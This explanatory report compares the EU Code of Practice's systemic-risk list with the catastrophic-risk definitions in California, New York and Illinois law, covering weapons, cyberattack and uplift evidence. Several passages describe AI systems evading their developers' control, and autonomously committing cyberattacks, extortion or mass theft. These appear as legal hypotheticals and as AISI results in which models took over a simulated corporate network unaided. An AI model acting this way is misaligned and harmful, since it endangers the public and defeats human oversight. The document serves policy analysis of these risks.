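The European Commission's first draft of the Code named cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The experts drafting it were still asking for basic advice, including on what makes a risk systemic and how to treat sexual abuse material and intimate images.

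The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved automated AI research, which the first draft had listed separately, into "loss of human oversight". The experts didn't explain this change specifically, but they wrote that they had clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. The second draft describes automated AI research as a capability, which is probably why they moved it. Signatories still have to consider it, but mainly as a way humans could lose control of a model, whereas the first draft also covered the pace of AI development.

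The second draft also gave practical criteria for choosing the named risks. Each risk should be recognised in major international frameworks, model providers should be able to assess it, and parts of it should already have been assessed. These criteria favour risks that developers already know how to test for, which is close to Carey's worry that companies will prefer risks they can measure. The experts removed the criteria from the third draft because the criteria might change and depend on a signatory's circumstances.

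In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said that the list of risks might belong in official guidelines instead of the Code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, and only signatories have committed to assessing all four risks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed large-scale discrimination from the fixed list. The experts changed the list because they wanted to focus it on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had considered. They mentioned the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Their explanation didn't name discrimination, but it was the only one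 of the second draft's five risks to leave the list.

The first reason is defensible, although the evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased is mixed. The argument from other laws is weaker, because manipulation stayed on the list even though the AI Act has separate rules on it and the third draft referred to the Commission's guidelines on those rules. The Act's requirements for recruitment software, which are among the most relevant to discrimination, have also been postponed and don't apply yet.

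The third draft required signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the four listed risks, but made tiers optional for all other risks.

Civil society groups quickly objected to the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Article 3(65) expressly covers fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to fundamental rights.

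The final Code only partly met these objections. It did not return discrimination to the fixed list, but under it signatories "will draw upon" the examples that were previously for "potential consideration". The experts also added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples, and they added to the sources the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

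However, the final wording made it easier to reject a risk after considering it. The third draft described a significant impact as large-scale negative effects. The final Code, like the Act, requires a significant impact on the Union market. Signatories must therefore consider more risks than under the third draft, but they can apply a stricter test to each.

### Legal standing

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, this applies to the duties in both Article 55 and Article 53, which covers general-purpose models more widely. The Code is meant to be used until European technical standards are ready.

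Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for a company, because the European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. But the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The chatbot provider could follow every step of Measure 2.1, conclude in good faith that emotional dependence isn't a systemic risk, and still have breached Article 55 if the Court of Justice later interprets "specific to" more broadly. Its records would at least help show that it had taken the question seriously.

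### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the page doesn't give a reason for the difference.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies assess systemic risks, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no such model.

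xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore made the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI or Google, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list either.

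A provider that hasn't signed the Code must demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". It has not committed to the four-risk list or the three-step search, so in principle it could organise its assessment quite differently. In practice it would have less room, because Recital 110 already mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and disinformation, and a provider that ignored one of them would need a convincing explanation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) predicted that the final Code would strongly influence how the Commission interprets the Act, which would also affect non-signatories.

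### Changes since July 2025

In September 2026, the European Commission still offered the 10 July 2025 version of the Code and had announced no revision on its page. According to the Commission, the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. A new version would not automatically bind existing signatories, because the AI Office would have to invite them to sign it.

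How signatories apply the Code can change sooner. A task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met in January 2026. It coordinates on guidance and technical developments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Recital (i) requires signatories to read the Code in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, so new guidance on "specific to", for example, could bring emotional dependence or discrimination into their assessments without any change to Appendix 1.

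## What makes a risk "catastrophic" under US state laws?

In California, New York and Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of three kinds. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such thresholds. The states' definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out many harms that EU law would require a provider to at least consider.

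### The outer test

California enacted this definition first, in section 22757.11(c) of its Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has the full text. A risk counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
- The developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
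- The harm is large enough: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things.

The statute's definition includes the words "storage" and "use", so a model that a company has never released can still pose a catastrophic risk, for example because somebody might steal it. The statute sets no minimum probability, so a developer must decide for itself whether, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths is "material".

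The last condition offers three routes to harm:

1. The model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

There are also three exclusions:

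1. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model.
2. Risks from the federal government's lawful activities don't count.
3. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The third exclusion adds little, because the main test already requires a material contribution.

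A harm that is large enough to meet the threshold must also arise through one of the listed routes. Suppose hospital software built on a frontier model misreads a drug label and recommends ten times the right dose, seriously injuring 80 patients in one night. That exceeds the 50-person threshold, arguably in a single incident. But the model didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and its mistake would probably not be one of the listed crimes. The risk of such an error is therefore probably not catastrophic in the legal sense.

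### Counting people and property

The natural reading of "more than 50" is that deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not added together, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold.

The statute doesn't define "serious injury". Its incident-reporting provisions use the narrower phrases "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", which suggests that severe psychological harm might count towards the threshold of 50. This is only an inference from the wording, and the harm would still have to result from one of the three routes.

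Property can be tangible or intangible, so both wrecked machines and stolen trade secrets can count. A fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count. If a cyberattack destroys $700 million of a chipmaker's equipment and the company's market value then drops by $12 billion, only the $700 million counts, which is below the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether lost business counts as property damage or loss. An attack that closes a port for two weeks may cost the port's customers billions in missed sales while damaging almost no property. An earlier draft of the bill covered damage to "rights in money or property", which would have made such losses easier to include, but the enacted text requires damage to, or loss of, property itself.

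The $1 billion figure is also not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so the threshold will slowly become easier to reach.

### The single-incident rule

Suppose three people, acting separately, each use expert help from a frontier model to make a toxic gas, and each attack seriously injures 30 people. The attacks fall outside the definition because none of them injures more than 50 people, even though they injure 90 in total. A single such attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet the definition.

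However, the definition covers risks as well as past events. Three attacks with 30 victims each would not be catastrophes in the legal sense, but they would be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk. After them, a developer would find it hard to argue that an attack with 51 victims was unforeseeable.

The statute doesn't define where one incident ends and another begins. If a single group released the gas at three railway stations on the same morning and injured 30 people at each, most people would call that one attack. The drafting history suggests a narrower reading. An earlier version of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A plan to attack three stations is clearly a scheme, and a developer could argue that schemes stopped counting when the legislature removed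 the word. The ordinary meaning of "incident" still seems wide enough to cover coordinated attacks on one morning, but it is much less likely to cover attacks by the same group over a year.

The same problem arises with financial losses. Suppose a model running without human supervision tricks 600,000 people into sending it $2,000 each over eight months. The earlier draft would have covered the $1.2 billion total as a course of conduct. Under the enacted text, a developer could argue that these were 600,000 small thefts rather than one incident. If the model instead took the same amount from those people's accounts in one night through a single flaw in a bank's software, the loss would much more clearly come from one incident.

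The main harms these definitions leave out are slow and diffuse ones. A signatory to the EU Code would have to list and analyse the risk in the previous section's example, a chatbot that makes 600,000 users harmfully dependent on it. In California that risk would not count as catastrophic, because the harm builds up over months and comes by none of the three routes. Discrimination in hiring and gradual job losses are excluded for the same reasons.

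California's legislators knew about AI harms that mostly could not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes biased models, privacy violations, propaganda spread by chatbots, labour market disruption and the danger of whole sectors depending on a few models.

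The committee explains that the bill follows the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up in 2024. The group recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. According to the committee, each of the three routes represents a capability that used to require expert knowledge.

This explains the weapons route well, since a search engine can point to papers on pathogens but cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen. It explains the single-incident rule less well, because a model that steals from 600,000 people without supervision is also doing something older technology could not, whether the theft takes one night or eight months.

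### Are the three state definitions the same?

The enacted definitions in New York and Illinois match California's almost word for word. They differ in punctuation, layout and number formatting.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11(c) | General Business Law, section 1420(3) | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, section 5 |
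| People killed or seriously injured | "more than 50" | "more than fifty" | "more than 50" |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimes named | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | The same | The same |
| Fall in equity value | Excluded, section 22757.16 | Excluded, section 1423 | Excluded, section 25(c) |
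| Separate definition for whistleblowers | Yes, covering all foundation models | None | None |

Summaries of these laws vary more than the laws themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine includes fraud among the crimes in the Illinois law, but the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't. All three statutes list "theft, including theft by false pretense", which covers taking someone's property by deception but not every kind of fraud. If a model forged thousands of ballots, for instance, that would be fraud but not theft.

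Gluck correctly calls the California and New York definitions identical, but paraphrases the threshold as "50+" people, when the statutes require more than 50. Gluck also describes the second route as any conduct that would be a crime, but the statutes name only four crimes besides cyberattacks.

The texts match because legislators copied them. In New York, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions but not its definition of harm. Illinois also modelled its law on the other two states' laws, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).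 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July.

California's Labor Code has a second version of the definition for whistleblowers, which covers any foundation model of a frontier developer, not only its frontier models. Suppose a company has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations and a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. A safety researcher at the company discovers that the smaller model gives expert help with nerve agents. The company's safety framework need not cover that model, but the law protects the researcher for reporting the danger to the Attorney General if it is specific and substantial and the researcher's job includes managing such risks. Illinois uses its ordinary definition for whistleblowers, so a report about the smaller model would not have the same protection there.

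The three states' definitions may not stay identical, though only the legislatures can change them. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but these don't cover the term "catastrophic risk". Under the New York State Senate's amended text, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must include any updates it recommends to the law in its annual report from 2028. Those could include a different number of victims or a broader definition of an incident. Illinois's emergency management agency must start making similar reports by 2029.

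### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The current definition grew out of two earlier ones, both of which used the term "critical harm".

The first was in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered four kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
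- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill set no number for "mass" casualties. Its cyberattack clause expressly included a "series" of attacks. Its last item could have covered dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024.

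Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not object to preparing for catastrophes, so the veto does little to explain why the definition of harm changed. SB 53 still focused on large models, although it imposed much lighter duties on their developers.

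The other early definition was in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the state legislature passed that year. The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon or through a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | First RAISE Act (replaced) | SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Laws now in the three states |
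|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Link to the model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled", with further conditions | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Several incidents together | A series of cyberattacks counts | No single-incident rule | A scheme or course of conduct counts | Single incident only |
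| Other grave harms | Yes | No | No | No |

The first RAISE Act would have treated the gas attacks differently. It would not have covered a single attack that injured 60 people, because its threshold was 100. It could have covered four separate attacks with 30 victims each, since they total 120 and the law did not require a single incident. The current definition is wider for one medium-sized attack but narrower for a series of smaller ones.

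The July 2025 figure comes from an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, the number had fallen from 100 to 50, and the reference to schemes was gone.

Some of the changes were concessions to several business groups that opposed SB 53 or wanted amendments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity value, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

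The lower number of victims is not on that list, and it was not a concession because it widened the definition. It may have been part of a trade for the narrower rule on incidents, but the committee's analysis gives no reason for it, or for California's decision to double the $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion.

### Why the causal test became looser

The first version of the RAISE Act counted harm that a human inflicted with a model's help only if it met three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The human's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The developer also had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

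Suppose one user in 10 million would try to make a nerve agent with a model's help. Any given user is extremely unlikely to try, but if the model has 100 million users, about ten will. Under the first RAISE Act, a developer and the state could have argued over whether an attack was a "probable consequence" of releasing the model. That question is largely irrelevant under the current laws, which require that the risk be foreseeable and material and that the developer's activity contribute materially to the harm.

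Gluck notes that New York dropped both the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests and describes the result as a broad standard. The most likely reason for the change is that the definition now serves a different purpose. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a loose causal test would have exposed them to penalties for crimes they had little part in. The current laws have no such prohibition and use the definition mainly to determine what developers must assess and disclose. A broad test burdens developers much less when it mainly adds to their assessment and reporting duties.

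New York's amended law keeps a small part of the older approach by allowing a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. This argument is not part of the definition, so it doesn't excuse the developer from assessing the risk beforehand.

Dropping the word "unreasonable" also changed what developers have to weigh. Whether a risk is unreasonable can depend on how useful the model is and how much it would cost to make it safer, but neither affects whether the risk is foreseeable and material. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people poses a catastrophic risk under the state laws even if it also helps cure diseases.

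### The federal proposals

The July 2026 text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring that kind of weighing back. It keeps the state definition's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, its single-incident requirement and its three exclusions, but changes the weapons provision. It adds "cyber weapon" to the four traditional kinds without defining the term, and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available".

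The more unusual addition is a benchmark called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer's safeguards meet it if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The benchmark would determine how much a developer has to do about catastrophic risks, without changing which risks count as catastrophic. Licensed outside organisations would use it to assess "very large" developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

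Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits, with a 5% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, more than the benefits, so the safeguards are inadequate. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $10 billion and the model passes. It would pass even if another cheap safeguard could cut the chance to 0.1%, because the benchmark compares the risk only with the benefits, regardless of what more the developer could do.

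Real assessments would be much harder because the bill's definition gives no method for comparing deaths with economic gains, and estimates of very rare disasters are uncertain. A developer's customers may also receive most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk. The benchmark does have one advantage over the state laws, which require developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks but don't specify how much reduction is enough.

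The FRONTIER Act would also define critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do. It would count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws count these only if they result in death or bodily injury.

The bill had not passed as of early December 2026. The full text of Trahan's revised version had not been published, so it was unclear whether the definition would change.

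Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The draft lists fewer catastrophic risks than the FRONTIER Act does. This could matter a lot, because the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The government could not use that power against a danger missing from the list, however many people it threatened.

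## How are weapons and cyberattack risks defined?

The EU's Code of Practice defines weapons and cyberattack risks by how much a model adds to what people can already do. California defines weapons risk by how good the model's help is, and it counts cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois copied California's wording, so the points below about California's definition also apply to them.

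### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The Code by Samwald and colleagues defines CBRN risk as the risk of "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the harm they could do. The definition covers dangerous materials as well as weapons, from design and acquisition to release and use.

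California's definition, in AGORA's copy of the statute, covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon. It doesn't mention accidents. Suppose a university laboratory follows a model's advice on growing a virus for vaccine research, and the virus escapes because the advice on containment was wrong. The Code covers that risk, but California's weapons clause doesn't, because nobody was making a weapon.

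The Code uses a relative test, comparing what people can do with and without the model, while California uses an absolute test, comparing the model's help with an expert's. A model can therefore meet either test without meeting the other.

A model might answer chemistry questions at any hour, however often a beginner asks, but no better than a good second-year student could. If 2 in 1,000 beginners could make a toxic gas on their own and 20 in 1,000 could with the model, the model makes success ten times as likely. Under the Code, that is surely a significantly lower barrier. But California's weapons clause doesn't seem to cover this help, because none of it is at expert level.

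Suppose a new model gives expert-level help, but no better than a free model from the year before, and 50 in 1,000 beginners succeed with either one. The new model meets California's test because its help is expert-level. The developer might reply that the model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that the older model would have made possible anyway, but that reply looks weak because the attacker would still have relied on the new model. Under the Code, the provider can argue that the barrier was already low and that its model didn't lower it further.

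Both tests are open to interpretation. Under the Code, CBRN risk "includes" lower barriers and greater impact, so it could also cover other ways a model might enable an attack. California doesn't define "expert-level", so it is unclear whether a model that matches a chemistry teacher but not a weapons engineer would meet the test.

### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Researchers call the difference a model makes "uplift": how much more a person can do with the model's help than with the means they would otherwise have. One simple measure is a ratio:

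uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

The result depends heavily on what people use when they don't have the model. Suppose 6% of beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with a new model:

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 1% | 6 times |
| Internet search | 2% | 3 times |
| Last year's best model | 5% | 1.2 times |

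All three figures are correct, but a provider that reports only the last one makes its model look almost harmless. The Code doesn't prescribe a baseline, but it mentions market analyses of other models' capabilities as one way to gather information about a risk, which gives providers some reason to compare a new model with existing ones.

Using earlier models as the baseline can hide a large increase that builds up over many releases. If each new model raises the success rate by 20% over the one before, no single increase looks large, but after ten releases the rate is about six times as high (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

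The Code partly guards against this. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know a good deal about the reference model's design and safeguards, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. But signatories may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so capability could still rise gradually.

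### Information that is already public

California's law sets a baseline, at least for information, because it excludes risks from information that people can already get in a "substantially similar form" without a foundation model. The baseline is therefore what people can find in libraries, on websites and through ordinary search engines. A developer can't use this exclusion by showing that another company's chatbot gives the same information.

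The exclusion clearly applies to a model that repeats an encyclopedia's description of how nerve agents affect the body. It is harder to apply to a model that gathers facts from 40 papers and arranges them into a plan for one user's equipment. The plan isn't public even though the facts in it are, and the phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the exclusion doesn't cover it. Advice on why a particular experiment failed is even less like published information. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model orders supplies or operates laboratory software for a user.

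It is unclear whether "publicly accessible" includes papers behind a paywall or a stolen manual on a hidden website. A chatbot's answer posted on a forum is also hard to classify, because the forum isn't a foundation model but the information came from one. A developer that could rely on such posts would escape the rule just because its own users had published its model's output.

The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion, but the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives replaces "expert-level" help with "assistance that is not publicly available". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has "not otherwise publicly available". Without "otherwise", a developer could argue that any help a public chatbot gives is publicly available, because anyone can ask for it. Under that reading, the most widely used models would pose no weapons risk. The summary shows that the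 sponsors didn't intend this, but the bill would be safer if it included "otherwise".

Even with "otherwise", the bill's test would depend more than California's on what help is already public. Its comparison includes foundation models, so once one company had released a model that gave a certain kind of help, its rivals could argue that the help was already public. The help wouldn't have to be expert-level, though, so the patient chemistry tutor could count if the public had nothing like it. A separate 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI that could "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a weapon. That wording is closer to the Code's because it concerns how much the AI helps.

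### Cyberattacks by people and by models

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. This includes making attacks easier to carry out or increasing their impact, for instance when a model finds software vulnerabilities, writes code to exploit them or helps attackers hit many targets at once. The definition applies whether a person or the model carries out the attack.

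California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a model writes malicious software that a gang then uses, the definition doesn't cover the attack, because a model's help counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Many attacks will fall between these two situations. For example, a criminal might tell a model to extort money from 30 electricity companies. Over a week, the model takes 4,000 actions to break into their networks and disable equipment. The criminal reads a summary twice a day and makes 12 decisions, such as which companies to threaten and how much to demand. The model does more than 99% of the work, and the damage comes to $3 billion, above California's $1 billion threshold.

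Read literally, California's definition doesn't cover this attack. It applies only when oversight, intervention and supervision are all absent, and the criminal supervised the model and intervened 12 times. The state could reply that oversight is "meaningful" only if a person can follow and stop the individual steps, and that nobody can follow 4,000 actions through 14 summaries. It could also argue that human oversight usually means a protection against harm, and that a criminal's supervision doesn't provide one. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. The literal reading seems stronger for this attack, but it would be much weaker if the criminal had given the model a goal and come back a week later.

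| Who does what | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A person attacks with software that the model wrote | Covered | Not covered |
| The model attacks and a person makes the main decisions | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A person states a goal and the model does the rest | Covered | Probably covered |
| The model attacks on its own initiative | Covered, possibly also as loss of control | Covered |

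The table assumes that the attack is large and sophisticated enough for the Code and causes enough harm to meet California's thresholds.

This gap matters more after an attack than before one. A model that can do 99% of the work can probably do all of it, so its developer has to consider the risk of an unsupervised attack anyway. But California's duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk applies only if such a risk has materialised. If criminals supervised the attack, the developer could argue that this duty did not apply, even after $3 billion in damage.

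The FRONTIER Act would close part of the gap because its term "cyber weapon", which it does not define, could cover a model's help to human attackers. But it is unclear whether a short piece of code that exploits one vulnerability would count as a cyber weapon.

### Measuring help with biology

Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift in biology. Both used internet access without AI as the baseline, which fits California's public-information exclusion fairly well.

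*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

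Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. The group with AI also tended to get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

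In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

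Models from 2025 therefore helped a great deal with computer-based tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Answers that beat experts' are evidence of "expert-level" assistance under California's law, while similar completion rates in the laboratory suggest little uplift under the Code. A developer in California could still object that answering exam questions well is not the same as helping to create a weapon.

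That objection had some merit for the models of 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. But it also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial might show a larger effect. The old result would therefore give a provider only weak evidence about a current model.

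Neither study is enough to determine what counts as "significant" under the Code. A 1.4-fold increase matters more when more people are able to complete the remaining steps to a weapon. The studies also had no group that used an earlier AI model, so their results don't show how much a new model adds over the one it replaces.

### Measuring cyberattack capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes results from a new range called Zero Energy, which simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. The researchers gave the models the goal of taking control of the company's research systems, but no further help.

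Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model AISI had tested solved an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts.

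The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

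The test fits California's definition well because the models worked without human supervision, but it fits the Code's less well because AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, the result is strong indirect evidence that models lower the barrier to attacks, since a criminal who can hand over most of the job for $168 needs far less skill than before. Direct evidence is weaker. Mondaq repeats a claim that people without security training used another model, Claude Mythos, to build working attack code, but gives no figures.

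Under the Code, the "model" that a signatory must assess includes versions of its most advanced models with few or no safeguards, so a provider has little basis for objecting that tests without safeguards don't describe the product it sells. California's law also requires a developer to explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and, separately, how it limits the risk from them.

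Companies' own thresholds don't settle the legal question either. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. This resembles California's wording, and it implies that a person who only sets the goal isn't really supervising the model. But the threshold doesn't require any particular amount of harm. To decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, its developer must also judge how much harm the same skills could cause to a bank or a power grid, how likely an attacker is to get past the safeguards, and whether defenders would stop the attack in time.

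### Specialised biological models

Some AI models that could matter for biological weapons are specialised tools rather than chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes researchers who used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Such models can be powerful with relatively little training.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the missing parts. Anyone can download the smallest version for research. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, although they describe these ratings as subjective and haven't tested them. They conclude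 that the AI Act ought to cover ESM3 but probably doesn't.

ESM3 may not qualify as a "general-purpose" model, and only general-purpose models can have systemic risk under the Act. Such a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

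The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise. Their criteria are more than 10^23 training operations and an ability to generate language, and the guidelines exclude models built specifically to model physical systems. Protein sequences don't seem to count as language under these criteria.

ESM3's smallest version may not meet the compute figure either. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, along with 771 billion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb (C ≈ 6 × N × D), a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 127 trillion tokens to reach that total, or 165 passes through the data. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need fewer than three passes. That total therefore probably belongs to the largest version, and the smallest version, which is the downloadable one, is probably below 10^23 operations.

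The Act's criteria for designating models below the systemic-risk threshold mention biological sequences as a type of input, which suggests that lawmakers had biological models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this power doesn't cover biological models that are too specialized to qualify.

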